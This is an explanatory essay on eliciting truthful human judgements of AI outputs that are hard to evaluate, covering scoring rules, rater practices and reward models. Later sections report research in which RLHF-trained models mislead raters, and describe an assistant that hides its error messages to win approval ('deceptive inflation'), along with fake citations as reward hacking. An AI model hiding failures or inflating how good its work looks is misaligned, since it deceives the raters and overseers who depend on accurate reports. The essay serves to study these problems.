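# Eliciting truthful human judgements of AI outputs that raters find hard to evaluate

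## What makes an AI output hard to judge, and what a truthful judgement is

Companies that build AI language models train and test them partly on human judgements. They pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to read two answers and say which is better. This works well when a rater can see the difference quickly. But with a long proof, a legal memo or a piece of software, a good answer and a bad one may look alike until somebody spends an hour on them. A rater paid a fixed sum per task has little reason to spend that hour, and the company often cannot tell whether she did.

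*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a setting in which the model knows more about the task than its raters do. An output's quality is knowable in theory but not immediately apparent, yet the raters' preferences still shape the model. AISI writes, "We think of this as a mechanism design problem". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Here, the designer is whoever sets the task, the questions and the payment rule. Payment is only one of the designer's tools, and AISI emphasizes others more: raters' sense of how sure they are, pooled opinions, discussion, and AI assistants.

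### From a comparison to a training signal

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer by giving each one a single score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers use human comparisons for the qualities that are hard to specify.

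The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that nobody observes the reward and that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. A rater who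 thinks both answers are bad cannot say so in a forced choice.

The formula also counts every choice as evidence of quality, however the rater made it. Suppose ten raters compare a sound answer with a faulty but polished one. Three investigate and choose the sound answer, while seven judge by appearance and choose the faulty one. The best-fitting gap is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, in favour of the faulty answer, and the developer will train the language model towards it. If the seven had tossed coins instead, the sound answer would have received 6.5 votes on average, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.62 points. Random carelessness therefore weakens the signal, but reversing it takes a shared habit such as judging by appearance.

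### Two patches to a payroll program

For example, a firm might ask a model to fix the part of its payroll program that rounds each payment to the nearest penny. Under the firm's pay rules, half a penny rounds up. The model writes two patches, and a rater must choose between them. Patch A is short, tidy and well commented, and it uses Python's built-in rounding function. Patch B is longer and uglier. It uses exact decimal arithmetic and spells out the half-penny rule. Both patches pass the program's existing tests, which include no half-penny amounts.

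Patch A can underpay employees. As a reply on the Python bug tracker explains, Python stores 2.675 in binary as a slightly smaller number, about 2.67499999999999982, which rounds to 2.67 at two decimal places. An employee owed £2.675 therefore receives £2.67, when the pay rules entitle her to £2.68. The rounding function works correctly on the number it receives, but it is the wrong function for this job.

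A programmer who knows binary arithmetic well might suspect this from reading the code, but most raters would not. AISI illustrates its problem with a similar case, in which judges cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will execute. The rater has to run patch A on an amount that ends in half a penny. Suppose that installing the program and thinking of the right case takes her twenty minutes. The result is costly information, meaning knowledge she can gain only by spending time, effort or money. The neat layout and the comments are a cheap signal, something she observes without investigating. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that an annotator who does not understand the relevant syntax may fall back on features such as style, which need not reflect the quality that matters.

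The question of whether patch A pays everyone correctly has a ground truth, a correct answer against which the designer could score a judgement. The question of which patch is better overall is less clear-cut. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that a rater who attends only to correctness may overlook readability and other traits that separate an excellent answer from a merely correct one. Even after running both patches, a rater would still have to weigh a lost penny against clean code. The designer wants her informed judgement, which is the verdict she would reach after learning everything relevant.

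*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) formally models the gap between present and informed judgement. Its running example is a consumer who must say what a new AI product is worth to her before she has tried it on her own writing or coding. Her choices now may not reveal the preferences she would have after processing the available information. The model assumes that each person can discover her own value with finite effort, and it treats her as the authority on that value, so nobody else holds relevant facts that she cannot access. This assumption looks reasonable for the payroll rater, who can reach an informed judgement in twenty minutes. It looks much less reasonable for a rater who could study the program's output all day and still not know what it meant.

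A truthful report matches what the rater believes now, whether or not the belief is correct. If a rater has only read the two patches, thinks A is better and chooses A, her report is truthful even though her belief is wrong.

### Three routes to the same bad report

Imagine that three raters, Joan, Priya and Marta, all choose patch A. The developer's data will contain three identical records.

Joan ran both patches, saw the missing penny and believes that B is better, but she chose A because she likes short code and wants future models to write more of it. Hers is the only dishonest report of the three. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport to pull a model towards their own tastes. It shows that existing RLHF algorithms can be manipulated in this way, and that a single such labeller can push the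 trained model arbitrarily far from what would serve everybody best. To prevent this, the developer has to make honesty the better policy for raters, through how it pays them or how it combines their reports. However, any algorithm that fully removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of labellers. The paper proposes an algorithm that takes a cautious median of what different labellers' data imply, which removes the incentive only approximately. These results show what strategic raters could do, but not how many people behave like Joan.

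Priya read both patches but didn't run them. She said A is better, and she believes it. A penalty for lying can't improve her report, because she didn't lie. She needs a reason to spend the twenty minutes it takes to run the patches, or a way to do it in two, such as a prepared environment where the patch runs at the press of a button. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, treats effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's strategy, so a scheme can secure one without the other.

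Marta tried hard, but she has never programmed, does not know how payroll rules treat half-pennies, and could not understand the output. A larger bonus would get her to spend more time on the question but would not improve her answer. It would help to use a different rater, give Marta some training, break the question into parts she can follow, or have an assistant explain the output to her. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast among 2,784 people checking figures from company emissions tables. They caught 82% of digit errors but 31% of errors that required a conceptual grasp of the rules, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth did not raise accuracy.

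Priya and Marta differ in degree. Marta could judge the patches after a few months' teaching, so her cost is also finite in the strict sense of Camara and colleagues' assumption. For a designer with thousands of comparisons to collect, "could not have understood" means that getting the rater to understand would cost more than anyone will pay for that judgement.

### Paying for an honest belief

A choice between A and B also doesn't show how sure the rater is. The designer could instead ask for the probability that patch A pays everyone correctly. If the designer can later establish whether it does, a well-chosen payment formula gives the rater the highest expected payment when she states the probability she actually believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score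 by stating her actual belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, and rescaled so that pay runs from 0 to 1, it reads

pay = 1 − (x − p)²

where p is the probability the rater reports, and x is 1 if patch A turns out to be sound and 0 if it does not. Let q be the probability she actually believes. Three lines show that she should report it:

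1. Her expected pay is q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²].
2. Its rate of change as she raises p is 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(q − p).
3. That is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so expected pay peaks at p = q and nowhere else.

If Priya is 80% sure that patch A is sound, she earns 0.84 on average by reporting 0.8, 0.80 by reporting 1, and 0.75 by reporting 0.5.

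Plausible alternatives fail this check. One pays the rater in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever proved true. Priya would then expect 0.68 for honesty and 0.80 for claiming certainty, so she would exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score is improper in general. Another pays a flat sum whenever the option the rater called more likely turns out right. That rule is proper but not strictly so, because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure can give the same report without losing anything. The designer therefore learns only which option each rater thinks is more likely. As Azar, Chen and Micali (2011) note in *Crowdsourced Bayesian Auctions*, the quadratic rule's scores also stay within fixed limits, unlike those of the popular logarithmic rule, so a designer can add a constant and promise that no rater will ever owe money.

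The argument assumes that the rater cares about her average earnings and nothing else that depends on her answer. Joan does care about something else, so the payment would have to outweigh it. The argument also covers only the belief Priya already has. Whether the rule gives her a reason to improve it depends on the size of the stake. If she honestly reports a belief of q, she earns 1 − q(1 − q) of the stake on average. If she runs the patch first and learns the answer, she earns the full stake, so investigating is worth q(1 − q) times the stake. With Priya's belief of 0.8, that is 0.16 times the stake. If she values the twenty minutes it would take at £4, the stake must be at least £25 to make running the patch worthwhile. Below that, she will truthfully report 0.8 and won't find the fault.

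### When the designer lacks the answer, or knows too little about the raters

All of this requires the designer to find out x. For a few tasks, the designer can prepare known-answer items. For the rest, the designer may be able to compare a rater's report only with other raters' reports, and then the rater's best strategy depends on theirs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no rater gains by departing alone. In Camara and colleagues' model, a strategy specifies which information to acquire and what to report after seeing it, so in equilibrium no rater can gain by changing either.

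One payment rule can have several equilibria. Suppose the designer asks raters whether patch A is sound, yes or no, and pays £30 to each rater whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If everybody else runs the patch, Priya does best to run it too. She is sure to match and keeps £26 after her £4 of effort, against an expected £24 for guessing "yes" on her 80% hunch. But if everybody else glances at the tidy layout and answers "yes", she can do the same and collect the full £30. Running the patch would cost her £4, and if she found a fault and reported it, she would lose the £30 as well. This is an uninformed equilibrium, in which nobody investigates because nobody else does, and in this example it leaves every rater better off than the honest one. One property that Manyika and colleagues require of a good mechanism is that it rules out such equilibria.

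The calculations above used Priya's belief of 80% and her cost of £4, which a real designer seldom knows. A mechanism is detail-free if its rules do not depend on such knowledge. Azar and colleagues, writing about auctions, apply the term to mechanisms whose designer does not know the distribution of the participants' valuations, and they trace the goal of designing such mechanisms back at least to the economist Robert Wilson. The participants may still know a great deal. In Camara and colleagues' model, they know the whole setting, including costs, and only the designer does not.

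A designer who knew the setting could choose a bonus just large enough to make investigation worthwhile. Without that knowledge, no fixed bonus is sure to be enough, because some possible setting would always require a larger one, as Camara and colleagues observe. Suppose a rater paid under the quadratic rule is 99% sure that patch A is sound, and values the twenty minutes it takes to run it at £4. She expects to gain so little from running it that the stake would have to exceed £400 to make it worthwhile.

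## How ratings of difficult outputs are collected

Advertisements for rating work usually offer an hourly rate rather than pay that depends on each judgement. To get careful judgements, AI companies rely on choosing suitable raters, instructing them and comparing their answers. Two companies have published detailed accounts of how they do this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons for training reward models, and includes the raters' guidelines. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by human experts.

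### Who gets the item

NVIDIA used outside firms to find and manage its raters, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. One of these firms, Scale AI, supplied a pool of raters for code, all with work experience in software engineering. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees. A rater in the general pool who came across the payroll patches would have to flag them as needing coding ability and skip them.

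The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. OpenAI then had other experts from the same occupations do the grading, so a professional software developer would compare the patches.

Companies such as Mercor handle much recruitment of this kind. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language news feature, describes one of them, an unemployed content marketer given the pseudonym Katya. An AI program interviewed her about her CV. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software before starting. Nobody told her whose model she was training. Her first project stopped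 after two days. Mercor then offered her another, rating chatbot conversations, with an induction session 45 minutes later.

Other recruiters approached a broader range of people. The Christian Science Monitor reported that firms competing for contracts with GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, sent many LinkedIn messages to people whose profiles mentioned writing, editing or a humanities PhD.

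Even strict screening only establishes what a rater is likely to know. For example, an engineer could build websites for ten years without ever having to decide how to round half a penny.

### What she sees and how long she has

An NVIDIA rater sees a conversation and two possible replies. She may search the web but may not use AI tools. She first scores each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Then she says which reply is better and by how much, and explains why in 10 to 50 words. Under the guidelines, she must put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity.

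For code, NVIDIA also asks whether the program has enough comments and follows an established style. Patch A does well on both, and a rater can confirm that in a minute. She will see Patch B's advantage only if she thinks of the half-penny case. If she finds the fault in Patch A, she can rate Patch B "much better", which is the rating the guidelines prescribe when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

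GDPval graders see the original request, any reference files and two or more pieces of work with no names attached. The work can still reveal which model produced it, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given task, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task from scratch. One such review costs $86 at median wages for the occupations concerned.

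To grade one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. At over an hour each, these amount to about a year's work for one person. Collecting three ratings for each item in NVIDIA's far larger set, at 109 minutes per rating, would take about 220,000 hours and cost about $10 million at the same wages. The real totals would be lower, because NVIDIA's items are much smaller jobs than GDPval's. Large developers could afford this. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have already paid billions of dollars to professionals who write standards for good work in their fields.

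Many raters get far less time. When Google was preparing its Bard chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, contractors without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws. OSnews, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported deadlines as short as three minutes. More recent accounts suggest the pressure continued. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group. More than half of the workers whose employers gave estimated times for tasks said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, citing the *Guardian*, describes a Google rater who felt pressed to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

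Incentives for accuracy can fail when raters have too little time. If running patch A takes twenty minutes and the rater has three, she will judge it by reading it, however much she would gain from being right. Some raters look for a quicker way to do the work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

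### What the form of answer does with ignorance

Marta, who has never programmed, has no idea which of two code patches is better. If the form offers only A and B, she must pick one, and the developer will record a preference she doesn't have.

NVIDIA's scale has six steps, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Raters who consider two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. That is reasonable if they understood both answers and found them equally good, but the form has no option for raters who cannot tell which is better. If they treat the answers as tied, they should all choose the shorter one too. Raters can mark "neither response is valid", but only when the answers are so bad that there is no point in choosing a winner.

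GDPval's graders may declare a tie. This spares them an arbitrary choice, but a tie still counts as a judgement that the two pieces of work are equally good. OpenAI's headline result was that graders rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, as better than or as good as the human expert's. A grader who called a tie because she couldn't find a difference would have raised that figure, even if the model's work contained a serious error.

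When raters can judge only some qualities of an output, separate scores for each quality work better than a single overall score, provided that raters can leave some blank. A rater comparing two code patches could say that patch A is easier to read and leave correctness for someone else to judge. But if she also has to give an overall verdict, she will probably base it on readability.

A written reason can expose a shallow judgement. If Priya writes that patch A is "shorter and better commented", a reviewer can see that she may not have run it. If she writes that patch A pays £2.67 where the rules require £2.68, a reviewer can check the claim in a minute. OpenAI used its graders' reasons to work out why models lost, and found that the most common cause was failure to follow instructions in full. Requiring a reason does not by itself make raters investigate, since they can write a fluent paragraph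 about layout. In a crude keyword count, 55% of NVIDIA's reasons for code ratings contained a word associated with correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", but a rater can write "accurate" without having checked.

With a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a good answer must meet, people do the difficult thinking before the rating starts. On Katya's first project at Mercor, hundreds of people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. For the payroll job, a good rubric would include the line "an employee owed £2.675 receives £2.68", so a rater would know exactly which amount to try. But if the person who wrote the rubric never thought of half-pennies, a patch could satisfy every line and still underpay people.

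### Permission to skip

The other option is to let the rater decline. Google once told contractors who evaluated its Gemini models to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics, to rate it. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, based on internal guidance it had seen, that GlobalLogic's contractors had new instructions. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes them: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors should instead rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

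One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the item to someone better. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. Both arguments have merit. A lay reader can notice a broken table in a legal memo, but her rating could still do harm, depending on how Google uses her note. An analyst who sees the note alongside the score can disregard her view of the law and keep her view of the table, while one who sees only an average score can't distinguish her rating from a lawyer's.

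NVIDIA's stricter rules require general raters to skip items that need coding ability or fluency in another language, and all raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, even inside a fictional story. This prevents many uninformed ratings, but it also leaves the data with no direct comparisons on some of the questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

The option to skip mainly helps with raters like Marta, who know they don't understand. Priya would not use it, because she sincerely believes that A is better.

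The option to skip also lets a rater avoid work, and how much she uses it depends on what a skip pays. Suppose the developer pays £5 per item. Running the patch takes Priya twenty minutes, which cost her £4, so she is left with £1. A two-minute glance costs her 40p and leaves her with £4.60. If a skip takes no time and pays nothing, she will glance and guess. If it pays £4.80, she will skip everything. No skip payment makes running the patch her best choice, because glancing always leaves her better off than running it. At about £4.60, skipping leaves her as well off as guessing, so a small preference for honesty would be enough to make her admit that she doesn't know. But to set that figure, the developer would have to guess how long a glance takes and how she values her time.

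If the rater is paid by the hour, her employer pays for the twenty minutes. She can then investigate without losing money, unless the employer also counts how many items she completes. A developer can look for abuse of the skip option by comparing skip rates between raters with similar backgrounds on similar items, or by including known-answer items that a qualified rater should be able to handle.

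### From several verdicts to one label

NVIDIA collected three to five independent ratings for each item. If any rater chose "neither response is valid", it dropped the item. Otherwise it kept the three ratings that agreed most and treated the rest as outliers. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the item, reasoning that the question was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. For the remaining items, it averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.

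Suppose five raters compare the payroll patches, with A shown first. Three only read the code and give −2, −2 and −1. Two run it and give +2 and +3. The procedure keeps the first three ratings, discards both informed ratings as outliers, and records −2, meaning that patch A is better. If there had been only three raters, who gave −2, −1 and +3, it would have discarded the item. The rule works well when mistakes are scattered and most raters know what they are doing, but when a fault is hard to find, the raters who find it are likely to be the outliers.

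NVIDIA measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two ratings of the same item) / (average squared gap between two ratings picked at random from the whole set)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. NVIDIA's data has a value of 0.890 overall and 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment and quality control, and to the filtering.

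The filtering alone can produce a figure nearly as high. If five raters ignored the answers and rolled a die to choose among the six steps, at least three would land on the same side of the scale, where ratings are never more than two points apart. The filter would therefore drop no items, because it could always find three ratings that agree on the winner, and kappa among the ratings it kept would be above 0.8. NVIDIA's raters clearly did better than chance, since a reward model trained on their data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test of such models, about ten points above earlier ones. But agreement measured before filtering would be a much better indicator of how well the raters understood the items.

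GDPval's figure is lower and easier to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the gap between their scores, and it averaged 71%. Two graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would average 50%. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made mistakes independently, 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. Accuracy could be much lower if graders share biases, such as a preference for tidy layouts, because they would then agree on wrong answers. It could be higher on questions of fact if graders differ mostly over taste.

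Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could more easily tell from an expert's. These comparisons get harder as models improve. When OpenAI asked other experts to review cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model's work.

Skilled people also disagreed in an early project by Ziegler and colleagues on training language models from human preferences. According to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, the project's researchers agreed with freelance raters on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. These rates are hard to compare with GDPval's because chance agreement depends on the number of options, falling from 50% with two to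 25% with four.

Kaufmann and colleagues also list other factors that can affect ratings, including a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or last, tiredness late in a session, and satisficing (settling for a quick answer that seems good enough). A developer can cancel out the effect of position by shuffling the order of the answers. In NVIDIA's data the average rating was −0.003, so raters had almost no overall preference for the first or second answer. Shuffling doesn't correct for a preference for tidy code, because patch A is equally tidy in either position.

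### What the pay buys

Raters' pay varies. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a report that some Bard reviewers earned $14 an hour. Futurism gives a range of $16 to $21 for GlobalLogic's raters in the United States, and the median in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was $15. Only 30% of workers in that survey said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

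Advertised rates for new work are higher. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which lists writing, coding and other training work as well as rating, showed a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* found that for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, one platform advertised $300 and another $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400.

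Twenty minutes spent running a patch costs the employer $5 at $15 an hour and $133 at $400 an hour. At the higher rate, the employer can replace Marta with someone who understands the work, but that person earns the same whether she runs the patch or only reads its comments. She has more to lose than Marta if a reviewer catches her guessing and the company drops her, but the reviewer would have to run the patch too in order to catch her.

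## What raters report when they cannot check

A rater who hasn't run patch A still has to fill in the form. Priya put the chance that it pays everyone correctly at 80%. She had some reason to, since people who lay out their code neatly probably make fewer mistakes. Her rating combines a guess about patches of this kind with her taste in code. It doesn't depend on what this patch does with £2.675, so she would have given the same rating to an equally tidy patch that rounded correctly.

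Guesses like hers can be right most of the time and still make poor training data. Perhaps 80% of tidy patches are sound when raters first see them. If the developer then rewards tidiness, the model will learn to write all its patches tidily, including the faulty ones, and raters will no longer be able to use tidiness to judge whether a patch is sound. The same can happen with references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that raters can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only by checking, and that "checking is the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

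### Approval rises while accuracy stands still

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on human raters. They trained two small language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' output from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. Raters did not know which version they were judging.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues scored the reading verdicts using answers from people who had read without a time limit, and the programming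 verdicts using about 34 tests for each problem.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. In the programming task, the model received a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. This rule was meant to imitate raters, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Training barely changed how often the models were right. Raters approved more of the output anyway, and made more mistakes:

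| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters in the first row did worse than chance, since random guessing between two answers is wrong half the time.

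The raters were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. A payroll rater who tested patch A only on £10 and £12.30 would be fooled in the same way.

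Raters also earned more for correct verdicts. On the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, but raters still had only three minutes. The programming bonus rewarded overstated confidence. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and a wrong one $1, against $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. A rater who is 60% sure therefore expects $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering 50%, but they acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities.

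### What the replication changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in the code. During training on the reading task, the program cut passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer. The language model could only guess, and in their re-runs it gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score whether an argument sounded right.

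They then repeated the training with general chat preferences, using the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored only the cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team defended the limits as a realistic imitation of raters without time to read long texts, but had not mentioned the limits in their paper.

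This considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the measurements of the raters less, because they did approve those wrong answers under those time limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they re-ran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

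A reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of an uninformed rater. When Chandna and colleagues trained a language model against one, it produced persuasive arguments but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy improved greatly when they restored the passage to both the language model and the reward model. Because they restored it to both at once, their result does not show how much of the gain came from better informing the reward model.

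### Experts with a few minutes per question

Experts also miss errors when no model has learned to mislead them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a test of difficult academic questions for AI models, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Almost 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted.

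The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the checks. Question writers first tested each question on several leading AI models, and only questions the models failed went forward. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds. The first was mainly intended to help the writers make their questions precise, with a single answer. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Each question came with a detailed solution. However, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

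FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. If all of those were wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score about 71%. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. Scale AI ran its own checks and added the results to the preprint in September 2025. Its experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a similar set of questions, or 25% when counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's. The remaining gap illustrates that specialists can disagree about what the literature shows even when they have time to check.

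The first filter probably raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got past the models. If each attempt had been a separate question, 5% of the official answers had been wrong, and no model had matched any of the wrong ones, then all 3,500 wrong answers would have survived, and their share would have risen from 5% to 27%. Only the reviewers could then have removed them, and they would have had to work through solutions that take a specialist far longer than a few minutes.

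### A choice reflects what the rater believes

The Bradley-Terry formula treats a choice as a comparison between two outputs. But a rater can compare only what she thinks the outputs are. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, therefore replace each output's score with the score the rater expects, given what she has seen:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(E(A) − E(B)))]

Here E(A) is the average value of everything patch A might turn out to be, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is.

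For the payroll patches there are two possibilities, that A is sound or that it underpays someone. Say that Priya values a tidy layout at 1 point and counts underpayment as a loss of 4. She is sure that patch B is untidy and sound, so it scores 0. She thinks there is a 20% chance that A underpays, which gives

E(A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = 0.2

The rater will choose A about 55% of the time. If she ran it, she would know it is worth 1 − 4 = −3 and would choose it about 5% of the time. Her values are the same in both cases. She is more likely than not to choose A whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is below 25%.

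Standard RLHF treats the 55% as accurate and scores A 0.2 points higher. Lang, Foote and colleagues work out what a model learns from such scores, using the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The rater sees only a log, so if it contains no error, she has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In their simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts.

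They call this deceptive inflation. The model increases how much the rater overestimates its work, and earns a higher apparent score. Too much suspicion from the rater leads to a different failure, overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to be underestimated less. In their second example, the assistant prints a long log that the user would rather not read, because without it a successful job would look like a skipped one. They prove that if the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, a model trained to look best must show at least one of these failures.

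### Recovering her values from her mistakes

If the developer knew what Priya believed about patch A, it could credit her rating to the patch she had in mind. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. They assume that people think about an output in terms of features, such as tidiness or the presence of a fault, and that its value is a weighted sum:

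true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ  reported value = Σ εᵢRᵢ

For each feature i, λᵢ is how strongly it is present, εᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and Rᵢ is how much she values it. A human belief model consists of the set of features, the λs, the εs, and anything the developer already knows about which values are possible. The developer observes the reported values and wants the true ones.

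Patch A is tidy and faulty, so its λs are 1 and 1. Priya's εs are 1 and 0.2. With t for the value of tidiness and f for the value of a fault, her rating gives one equation:

t + 0.2f = 0.2

Her real values, t = 1 and f = −4, satisfy it. So do t = 0.2 and f = 0, which would mean she doesn't care about faults, and t = 0 and f = 1, which would mean she likes them. Even with a million ratings of patch A from people exactly like Priya, the developer couldn't tell these apart. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for all the differences in true value that would leave every reported value unchanged.

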